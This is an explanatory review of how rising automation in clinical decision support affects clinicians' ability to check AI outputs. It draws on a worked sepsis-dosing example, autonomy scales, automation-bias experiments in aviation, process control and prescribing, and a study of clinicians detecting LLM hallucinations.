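# How the degree of automation affects clinicians' ability to check AI outputs

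## Levels of automation and what it takes to check an AI output

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations. Simple versions warn of drug interactions. Newer versions, many built on machine learning, estimate a patient's risk of getting worse, summarise the record or propose a treatment, and some devices change the treatment themselves. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a clinician who reviews the output. Toro-Tobon (2026, *Clinician in the loop*) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this safeguard, but he calls it fragile to assume that clinicians can look after patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software at the same time. How fragile that assumption is probably depends on how much the software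 has already done when the clinician reviews its output.

The differences are easier to see with an invented patient. A woman in intensive care has septic shock, meaning that an infection has lowered her blood pressure so much that her organs get too little blood. A pump gives her 0.15 micrograms per kilogram per minute of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. A sensor connected to a tube in her artery shows a mean pressure of 55 mmHg, and her team wants at least 65. An AI that helps set the dose uses that reading and calculates a dose of 0.20. But someone has lowered the bed, so the sensor is now about 20 centimetres above her heart and reads about 15 mmHg too low. Her real pressure is about 70, so she doesn't need more of the drug.

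### One patient at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) sets out a scale from 0 (no AI) to 4 (AI acts with no human backup). The levels differ in how the human and the software reach a decision together and in who is responsible for it. The paper's two running examples are self-driving cars and drug dosing, the second because members of the group had built an AI that recommends sepsis treatment.

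At level 0, the nurse reads 55, may notice that the sensor is wrong, and adjusts the pump. Festor and colleagues use this level as the baseline for the higher levels. Errors also happen at the baseline, since a tired nurse can raise the dose because of the same false reading. A silent trial also leaves the patient at level 0, because the AI runs on live patients' data but the hospital hides its output from the treating staff.

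At level 1, a screen shows the recommendation, and the doctor decides whether to follow it and is responsible for the decision. Nothing reaches the patient until someone adjusts the pump, so the error is still harmless when the doctor checks the recommendation. Festor and colleagues conclude that this level places fairly low demands on the AI, because a malfunction should hardly affect the decision. That follows only if the doctor would have decided the same way without the screen, which is doubtful once she has seen a number. Hospitals have some choice over when she sees it. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician makes an initial review before seeing the AI output, from a concurrent one, in which the output is available from the start. In the sequential workflow, the doctor already has her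 own dose in mind when 0.20 appears, and the disagreement gives her a reason to check the sensor.

At level 2 the AI changes the dose while a human, who is still responsible, watches continually and can take over at any time. The pump steps up to 0.20 and the displayed pressure climbs from 55 to 65, while the real one climbs from 70 to 80. The nurse can stop the increase only after it has begun, and the rising reading misleads her because it makes the treatment seem to be working. She also needs to see more than a recommendation. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a qualitative study, argues that to oversee a system that acts, clinicians may need to know its current state, what it has already done, what it intends to do next and the conditions under which it hands over or stops.

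At level 3, nobody watches continuously. The AI runs the pump and alerts a human when it is too uncertain; if it also withholds its output, this is called abstention. Festor and colleagues allow the human response to be delayed if the delay suits the task. They also require the AI to recognise states in which its output might be inappropriate, a requirement absent from the lower levels. This is difficult with the misplaced sensor, because a steady 55 is an ordinary reading in septic shock. The data may therefore not make the AI uncertain, in which case it would not alert anyone. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, describes similar diagnostic software that sorts images into positive and negative and shows the original to a health professional only in borderline cases. If the software is confidently wrong, no one sees the image unless an audit happens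 to select it.

Level 4 also removes the backup. No one can catch an error in this woman's dose, though staff might still notice over hundreds of patients that complications have become more common. In 2021 Festor and colleagues called level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing and doubted that it would ever be desirable in health care.

| Level | Who changes the dose | What remains of the check | When someone can stop an error |
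| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Human | No AI output to check | Does not apply |
| 1 | Human, with the AI's suggestion in view | Judging each recommendation | Before it reaches the patient |
| 2 | AI, under continual watch | Watching actions as they happen | While it takes effect |
| 3 | AI, which can call for help | Answering calls and auditing records | When the AI calls, or afterwards |
| 4 | AI alone | No check on single cases | Only by changing or withdrawing the system |

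Another vocabulary places the human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but "on the loop" is used in different ways. In a diagram from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, the AI acts independently while a human on the loop supervises and intervenes if needed, which sounds like level 2. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use the same phrase for asynchronous oversight, where the AI acts first and staff review flagged or sampled cases later. That is much closer to level 3. They judge such an arrangement by whether staff detect errors while correction is still possible. With noradrenaline, staff have only minutes to do so because the drug takes effect almost at once. A review the next morning may improve the system, but it is too late to help the patient.

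Sources also disagree about who is responsible for decisions made with AI. Festor and colleagues assign responsibility to the human up to level 2 and to the AI from level 3. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* reports the view of David Lyell, a researcher there, that the clinician should always be responsible, and in the AMIA diagram, humans remain responsible across the whole range. Software cannot pay damages or appear before a medical board, so "AI" in the Festor scale presumably means the companies that build the system and the hospitals that install it. Assigning responsibility does little to help clinicians check outputs, since a nurse who is held responsible for a dose change she had no opportunity to see still has no means of catching it.

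### Stages as well as levels

A single scale of automation doesn't show which parts of a task the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a low or high level, independently of the others. An ordinary infusion pump automates the fourth stage almost completely but not the third, because it delivers the dose a human has chosen. The bedside monitor covers most of the first stage. Software that predicts a fall in blood pressure over the next hour covers the second, and software that recommends a dose of 0.20 covers the third. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of the task the machine does overall, counting both the stages it covers and how fully it does each.

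The stage of automation changes what a clinician must do to check an output. Checking means comparing the output with other evidence and deciding whether it is right for this patient. If the AI reports that the last lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) was 3.1, the clinician can confirm it with one look at the laboratory results. To check "raise noradrenaline to 0.20", the clinician has to find the blood pressure and its trend, the fluids given so far, the heart's function and the urine output, and then combine them. The second check has higher verification complexity, meaning it takes more mental work to find and combine the facts. Each sentence in a summary of the record is easy to look up, but finding what the summary has left out means reading the whole record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

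Summaries and risk scores belong to the second stage. Formally they only inform decisions, but in practice they can influence them heavily. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, observe that European rules use the manufacturer's stated purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving one, while the actual influence is visible in clinicians' behaviour, since they often rely on scores and alerts even where they keep the formal authority to decide. One of the paper's examples is a tool that reorders patients' scans by suspected disease, and so determines whose scan a doctor reads first without making a diagnosis. Similarly, if the unit habitually reviews noradrenaline whenever the predicted risk of low blood pressure passes 80%, the score determines when a doctor comes to the bedside, and no doctor comes if the score is falsely low. If a summary omits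 the woman's long history of high blood pressure, the doctor may aim for 65 instead of a higher target, without ever having accepted or rejected advice about the dose.

Two systems at level 1 can differ greatly in how much they influence treatment, even though both are called "decision support".

### Other scales, and why the device alone does not fix the level

Lyell and his colleagues at Macquarie studied AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved and classified them by how the clinician and the device divide the task. With an assistive device, the clinician and the device do overlapping work. For instance, both look for cancers on a breast scan, and the clinician has to decide whether she agrees with the device's marks. A device that provides autonomous information supplies something the clinician does not produce herself, such as a measurement of heart rhythm, and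 she uses it to make her decision. A device that makes an autonomous decision answers the clinical question itself, and either the device or a clinician then acts on the answer.

Macquarie University gives IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease, as an example of the last class. A general practitioner can refer patients on its findings without interpreting the retinal photographs. This looks like level 1 on the Festor scale, since the software does not act on the patient and a doctor makes the referral, but nobody judges the output before acting on it. Lyell's classification is more informative for catching errors because it describes who checks the output, while the Festor scale describes who acts.

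Magrabi, Lyell and Coiera (2023), in *Automation in Contemporary Clinical Information Systems*, applied the three classes to 62 studies of AI in clinical settings from 2021 and 2022, only four of which were randomised trials. Of the systems studied, 65% were assistive, meaning users had to confirm or approve what the AI produced. These studies therefore provide the most evidence about systems where the clinician still judges each output, and rather little about the other classes.

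Bitterman and colleagues, like Festor's group, adapted their grades of automation from the car industry. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists Bitterman's five grades: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The paper cautions against inferring from them that responsibility passes from doctor to designer as automation rises, because the algorithms at every grade depend on the many people who helped to define them. The numbering also differs between scales, so a hospital buying a "level 3" device needs to know which scale is meant. Decision support is the second grade for Bitterman but level 1 for Festor. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, level 3 is the first at which AI may act on the patient's surroundings, with the dentist supervising and able to interrupt. On the Festor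 scale, action begins at level 2 and continuous supervision has ended by level 3.

Even on a single scale, a device has no fixed level of automation. Festor and colleagues insist that a level makes sense only relative to the environment and the task, and staffing is part of that environment. Suppose the hospital installs the noradrenaline system at level 2, with one nurse for each patient. If at three in the morning the nurse is covering two other beds and looks over only when an alarm sounds, the system is effectively running at level 3. This is worse than running a system designed for level 3, because a designer who counted on constant supervision had no need to build in the ability to recognise uncertainty and call for help. A level 1 system, which only makes suggestions, can change in the same way. If a doctor at the end of a shift approves forty recommendations in a row, taking a second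 or two to click on each, the system is effectively acting on its own.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, proposes replacing the single label with four separate descriptions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow proceeds without human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. Four descriptions are more cumbersome than one number, but they would show what changed on the night shift, where only the third is different.

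### What a real check needs

A clinician's presence does not guarantee that an AI output is properly checked. In a Lancet viewpoint, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval (abstract in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop*, 2026). The viewpoint is an argument and gives no rate at which this happens, but it raises the practical question of what effective review would require.

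In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande and two co-authors name four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The case of the patient with the misplaced sensor suggests that clinicians also need independent information and a standard for judging whether an output is correct.

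In practice, the doctor first needs information that the error has not affected. If she checks the recommended 0.20 against the pressure on the monitor, the two will agree perfectly, because the AI used the same false reading. She could instead measure the pressure with an arm cuff, feel whether the patient's hand is warm, or check the height of the sensor. An explanation from the AI ("pressure below target for 20 minutes") would not help, because it repeats the false reading.

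How often an AI produces recommendations affects how much time a doctor has to check each one. An AI that updates its advice every 15 minutes for each of 12 patients produces 48 recommendations an hour, or one every 75 seconds, for a doctor who has other work. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, lists excessive volume, too little time and an inability to detect errors reliably among the reasons a nominal human in the loop is insufficient. It proposes matching the control to the risk, so that an audit afterwards may be enough for administrative tasks, while treatment decisions require control points before the action.

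Whether the doctor can detect errors depends on her competence. She must be able to dose noradrenaline herself, and she must know enough about the AI to guess where it fails, for example that it uses the arterial reading without checking whether it is accurate.

*The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, calls for overseers to have both the authority and the technical means to adapt the system or switch it off. Even then, clinicians can be under pressure not to overrule the AI. Toro-Tobon describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may go through an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient, and she faces liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. Accepting the flag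 means less paperwork and less legal risk for her, which pushes her to agree with the AI even if she thinks it is wrong.

### Sepsis dosing often has no agreed right answer

The remaining condition is a standard of correctness, the only one a hospital cannot supply through better staffing. When software looks for a stroke on a brain scan, further imaging or a second reader can usually establish whether it is right. Festor and colleagues explain that dosing fluids and noradrenaline-like drugs in sepsis is different because the treatment has no established gold standard. Clinicians pursue several aims that can conflict. For example, large volumes of fluid may improve the heart's output for a while but raise the risk of kidney failure later. The effects also take different lengths of time to appear. Blood pressure responds immediately and the kidneys over hours or days, while survival may become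 clear only after weeks, by which time many other decisions have influenced it.

The group's own system, the AI Clinician, illustrates the difficulty. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy for making successive decisions that maximises some measure of long-run success, here from records of how doctors treated past patients. Its designers wanted it to improve on those doctors, so when it disagrees with the doctor at the bedside, the disagreement may be an error or an improvement. They cannot let the software try out doses on patients to find out, and they lack a good enough simulator of the human body to use instead. They also have to choose whether to reward the software for immediate, intermediate or delayed effects, and each choice defines a correct dose differently.

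Some of this difficulty goes away when a device works toward a target set by a clinician. If a doctor orders a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg and the machine adjusts the drug to hold it (closed-loop control), she can compare the measured pressure with the target. When the AI also chooses the target, she has no target of her own to compare the result with. Festor and colleagues think true autonomy begins here, where the system no longer works to a precise human specification.

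Doctors can still detect some errors in sepsis dosing, such as a sensor at the wrong height or a dose ten times too large. But when the reading is correct, they usually cannot establish whether a dose of 0.20 would have been better for the patient than 0.17. A study that counts how many wrong sepsis recommendations doctors catch has to use errors large enough for experts to agree on, and its result applies to errors of that kind.

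### Terms for the ways a check fails

Five terms recur in the research on these failures.

- Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid in place of one's own search for evidence. Example: the doctor sees 0.20 on the screen and approves it without looking at the sensor.
- A commission error is acting on wrong AI advice. Example: she raises the dose although the real pressure is 70.
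- An omission error is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. Example: the sensor hangs too low, the AI takes a real pressure of 55 for 70 and stays silent, and nobody treats the patient.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the clinician catches. Example: of 10 wrong recommendations she rejects 7, a rate of 70%.
- The false override rate is the share of acceptable AI outputs that the clinician rejects. Example: of 90 acceptable recommendations she rejects 18, a rate of 20%.

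Automation bias is a tendency that can produce the two kinds of error, but these errors can also have other causes, such as lack of knowledge. *The EU AI Act* distinguishes automation bias from confirmation bias, in which clinicians welcome the AI's conclusion when it matches their own first impression and dismiss it when it does not. A doctor with confirmation bias will miss the errors she shares with the AI and will also reject good advice.

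The two rates need to be read together, because a doctor who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% but is useless as a check. The doctor in the example rejected 25 of 100 recommendations. A colleague who rejected 1 of the 10 wrong ones and 24 of the 90 acceptable ones would also have 25 rejections on record, but a detection rate of 10%. Poursoltan and colleagues note that close agreement between clinicians and an AI may reflect appropriate reliance or overreliance, and that few edits to an AI draft may mean a good draft or a careless reader. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong, either. They cite a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the human was wrong in nearly half of the discrepancies. To calculate a detection rate from overrides, someone has to review the cases and establish which outputs were wrong.

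## Laboratory experiments on degree of automation outside medicine

In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which outputs will be wrong and count how many participants notice. They can also give one group an aid that only diagnoses a problem and another an aid that also acts on the diagnosis. Most of these experiments simulate aviation or process control, usually with students, and they test an argument decades older than modern AI.

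### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and cockpits where computers had taken over routine control. She argued that designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to check that the machine is working and take over when it isn't.

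Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who has only watched the machine for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and takes over only when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Operators' knowledge of the process also depends on practice, because they build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their staff had learned under manual control, and that later staff would never learn them.

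The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time for that.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the woman with septic shock began to bleed, a pump that kept raising her noradrenaline to hold her blood pressure at 65 would make the monitor look normal until the drug could no longer compensate.

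When a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check those decisions by redoing them in real time. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, and it is unclear how reliable that judgement is if human judgement was already inadequate. The same problem arises with the AI Clinician in sepsis dosing.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short part of each shift, or else practice on a simulator. But she advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

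She argued from scattered studies and ran no experiment of her own. Later work in aviation supports her claim about practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flight practice predicted the quality of a manual precision approach better than total flight experience did. Some regulators require recent practice. In the United States, a reactor operator keeps an active licence only by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter, and an airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days.

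### Eighteen experiments combined

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve results while the machine works and make them worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014 to test this prediction. The team found 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

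The experiments used different tasks and rarely reported effect sizes, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment, manual work ranked zero, and a system ranked higher if it covered a later stage of the task or did more within a stage. The team then ranked the conditions by their results, treating two as tied unless they differed significantly. Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if every increase in automation comes with an increase in the outcome, −1 if every increase comes with a decrease, and around 0 if there is no pattern.

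| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing the current state of the system) | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit during routine operation is the most consistent result. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. Situation awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in the other four. Because the method uses ranks, a small but significant loss counts as much as a disastrous one, so the averages don't show how much performance declined.

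They also don't measure how well people catch errors. "Breaks down" here means that the aid stopped working, which is usually obvious, and participants had to do the task by hand. The team counted following wrong advice separately, as a sign of poor situation awareness, along with questionnaires about what participants knew. The −0.34 therefore estimates how well people cope without the aid, and the rate at which they detect errors could follow a different pattern.

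The team then looked at six experiments comparing aids that only analysed information with aids that also selected an action. In these experiments the trade-off was much stronger, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that choosing an action forces people to keep track of the situation, so when the aid chooses for them, they lose track and perform worse once it stops.

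The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same group in Berlin. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes one of them. In that experiment, performance after the breakdown suffered when the aid had been carrying out actions. Participants whose aid had only recommended actions coped about as well as those whose aid had only given a diagnosis.

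The boundary has somewhat better support when the aid gives wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either version than with no aid, and worst with the version that made recommendations. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated military command decisions, where accuracy fell most when the aid had named a single best option.

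### The life-support experiment

Manzey and colleagues recruited 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part failed, for example when a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

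Four groups of 14 students took part. The first worked without help. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and the third had an aid that also listed the necessary actions. The fourth group's aid carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed them. All three aids gave the same diagnoses. Students could check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Checking the hardest faults also required a test intervention in the system. The researchers told students that the aid was reliable but not perfect and that they should check it. They also logged the students' clicks.

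After a day of training, each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. The aids were available in the second, third and fourth blocks, and everyone worked by hand in the first and fifth. The aids' first 18 diagnoses were correct, and the nineteenth was wrong.

The aids helped students when their diagnoses were correct. Students with an aid ordered the correct repair first time in nearly 100% of cases, compared with 91% for those without one. The group with the most automated aid identified faults in 21 seconds, while the other two aided groups took 28. All three groups received identical diagnoses, so the diagnoses can't explain the difference in speed, which Manzey and colleagues link to less checking. Across the aided groups, students completed 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, the group with the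 most automated aid tended to skip the test interventions. This is consistent with the idea that people check less as faults become more complex to verify.

Six of the 14 students with the diagnosis-only aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, as did 7 of the 14 who also received recommendations and 5 of the 14 whose aid carried out the actions. Overall, 24 of the 42 students (57%) rejected it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. So students with this training could usually identify the fault, and having an aid made many of them miss it.

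The three aided groups did not differ significantly, but this is weak evidence against the idea that more automation weakens the check. With 14 students per group and one wrong diagnosis each, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large difference. All three groups also checked a diagnosis and needed the same readings to do so. The result might have been different if the more automated aid had produced outputs that were harder to verify.

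Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid, they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked participants what they had checked and seen. The results pointed to three ways of going wrong: checking too little, checking without attention, and noticing the contradiction but trusting the aid anyway. Seeing the aid fail also affected the students more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

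When the aids were switched off, all groups could still diagnose faults. The group with the most automated aid had become slightly worse at keeping oxygen within its limits by hand, while the other two aided groups had improved considerably. The researchers call the evidence for this decline weak.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted for some time that results like these apply to complex workplaces. Like Charles Perrow, who wrote about industrial accidents, they think simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so experiments on small tasks can't predict how people will perform in a large plant.

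*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports an experiment with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used software that guided them through procedures at different degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack hypothesis predicts that it falls. The expected effects on workload and on handling a failure did not appear.

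Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most important is that a valve in the plant failed while the software kept working, and it would not be surprising if better software helped crews deal with that. The study also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failure, and its eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference. Situation awareness was measured by asking operators how important various plant readings were, which they could know from training without knowing the current readings. Finally, the operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, and Wickens and colleagues thought the paper gave this too little weight.

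In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion that evidence for the trade-off in complex work is lacking. Other results from expert settings are mixed. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness, as the lumberjack effect predicts. An experiment with air traffic controllers, included in the 2014 meta-analysis, showed no relation between automation and performance, whether or not the automation was working.

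The objection about the valve seems decisive for the question of catching AI errors. The nuclear study is comparable to testing whether hospital staff notice a patient getting worse while the AI works properly. That matters too, and it is encouraging that automation did no measurable harm there, but the result doesn't show whether experts would notice a wrong recommendation. Jamieson and Skraaning make a stronger point when they note how little of the evidence comes from experts. Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments.

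### Rare errors and the cost of vigilance

As AI improves, its errors become rarer, which may weaken human checking even if the degree of automation stays the same. Drawing on earlier research, Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. This differs from the half-hour limit that Bainbridge described, which comes from attention declining during a long watch. Even a fresh reviewer can miss an error because she has stopped expecting one.

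Harm can fall even when doctors catch a smaller share of an AI's errors. Naito gives the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p the share that are wrong and d the detection rate. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them wrong, and doctors catch 70% of the errors, missing 30. If a better version is wrong 1% of the time and doctors catch only 40% of its errors, they miss 6. Patients are safer, but nearly all of the safety comes from the software, because doctors now stop 4 errors instead of 70. A hospital that counts on doctors to compensate if the software gets worse would be overestimating their ability to catch errors.

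Researchers have measured missed errors and lapses of attention in people, but two related mechanisms have so far been described mainly in economic models. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon developed one of these models, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They argue that motivating people to oversee an AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

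A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an employer can't observe how carefully a worker checks the AI's output, and so pays a bonus B whenever the final result is correct. The AI is wrong with probability p, and checking catches an error with probability d but takes effort that the worker values at c. Checking is worthwhile for the worker only if p × d × B is at least c, so the bonus must be at least c / (p × d). If the worker values the effort at $1 and checking always catches the error, the bonus must be at least $10 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $100 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The employer also pays this bonus in almost every case, including all those in which the AI was right.

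Few hospitals pay doctors per correct decision, and a doctor who cares about her patient has a strong reason to check without a bonus. But she also has other patients. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, the minute she spends verifying one may do more good for another patient, so skipping the check can be reasonable. Her effort is also hard to track directly. A hospital could log whether she opened the laboratory results, but 11 of Manzey's students opened everything they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

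The other model, by Gan and Gan, expresses Bainbridge's point about practice mathematically. An organisation uses an automated checker alongside human experts and decides how much to spend on keeping the experts in practice. Human skill is less valuable while a better checker is working, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In their numerical example, moving from the least to the most informative checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. When the checker first fails, however, the organisation with the most informative checker detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for the organisation with the least informative one. These percentages depend on assumed values and don't predict results in any real organisation. Gan and Gan say that the field evidence, including a colonoscopy study, shows weaker unaided performance after routine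 automation but does not isolate the cause.

### What applies to a hospital ward

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to clinicians. In the life-support task, the readings always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and a student could find them with a few clicks. A doctor checking a noradrenaline dose may have no such evidence, which would make her detection rate lower than 57%. But she also has years of training and a real patient in front of her, which could make it higher. Only experiments with clinicians can show which matters more.

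If the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action also applies on hospital wards, software that recommends a dose would weaken clinicians' checking more than software that predicts a fall in blood pressure. This is worth testing, but the evidence is too weak to support a purchasing rule, particularly since a recommendation is also harder to verify than a prediction made from the same data. The experiments don't separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of automating the choice.

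The difference between an outage and a wrong output does carry over, because the two demand different things of staff. In an outage they need to be able to dose by hand, whereas with a wrong output they first have to notice the error. A drill that switches the software off practises only manual dosing. Bainbridge's advice on outages depends on whether someone can safely shut the process down and how quickly it gets out of control. Staff can't safely stop a noradrenaline infusion in septic shock, just as a pilot can't stop an aircraft in flight, so someone who already knows the patient's condition has to take over within minutes.

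The life-support experiment left the higher levels of automation largely untested. Even its most automated aid needed a student to confirm each plan, so nobody had to supervise a system that acted by itself or wait for it to call them. The sessions also lasted four and a half hours at most, far too short to show the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

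## Experiments in which clinicians are given wrong AI output

Several research groups have given wrong AI output to doctors, surgeons and medical students and counted how often they noticed the errors. Participants caught about one error in six in some experiments and more than half in others. The difference is probably due partly to how hard the output was to check, an explanation medical researchers proposed in 2017.

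### Verification complexity and the prescribing experiment

Lyell and Coiera reviewed the research on automation bias that year and tried to explain an inconsistency in it, which Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) summarise in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Most human-factors researchers believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, but it also appeared in some single tasks and not in others. Lyell and Coiera proposed that the difference depended on how complex it was to verify that the automation was working correctly. This complexity seems to add up across simultaneous tasks, so the proposal could also explain the older findings.

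Lyell and colleagues then ran an experiment with 120 students in the last two years of medical school. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, and each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. The software warned about the dangerous medicine for three patients, and three others had no software check. For the remaining three, the software missed the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one instead. A student could therefore make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine, a commission error by leaving out the safe one, or both.

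| Software | Omission errors (share of scenarios) | Commission errors (share of scenarios) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct warnings helped a great deal, but students whose software was wrong did much worse than students who had no software. The researchers had told the students that the warnings were occasionally incorrect, and that they should always check them against a drug reference built into the system and believe the reference if the two disagreed. A single check of the reference could have exposed a false warning, but the students followed nearly two thirds of the false warnings.

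Practicing prescribers might do better than these students. Only 7 of the students had any training in electronic prescribing, and even without software, the group missed about half of the dangerous medicines. The software was wrong for half of the patients it covered, an error rate that would be intolerable in a hospital.

The experiment found no significant effect of scenario complexity on students' error rates when the software was wrong. The simpler scenarios contained 6 relevant facts and 3 medicines, and the complex ones contained 17 and 8. Students made omission errors in 79% of the simpler scenarios and 75% of the complex ones, and commission errors in 69% and 64%, respectively. Interrupting the students also made no difference.

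This is weak evidence against the theory, though. Students without software missed the dangerous medicine about as often in simple scenarios (46%) as in complex ones (48%), so the extra facts may not have made it harder to find. Checking a false warning about one drug also takes only one lookup, however long the rest of the list is. Verification complexity could still plausibly explain differences between tasks, but this experiment didn't confirm that it does.

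### Errors in fluent text

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce output that is harder to check than a drug warning. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), Sam Ashoo, a physician who writes about medical AI, describes three checks: whether the cited sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, whether the model has interpreted them correctly, and whether its conclusion follows and suits the patient. A doctor can check a citation by opening it, but to check the conclusion she may have to read the studies and reconstruct the whole argument, so the AI saves her little work. She can't rely on the model's explanation of its reasoning instead, because the model generates that too, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

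Ashoo reports a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations, meaning statements the model had made up, in medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so apparently they either didn't read the high-stakes material more carefully or didn't catch more by doing so. The encounters were simulated, and experienced specialists might catch more.

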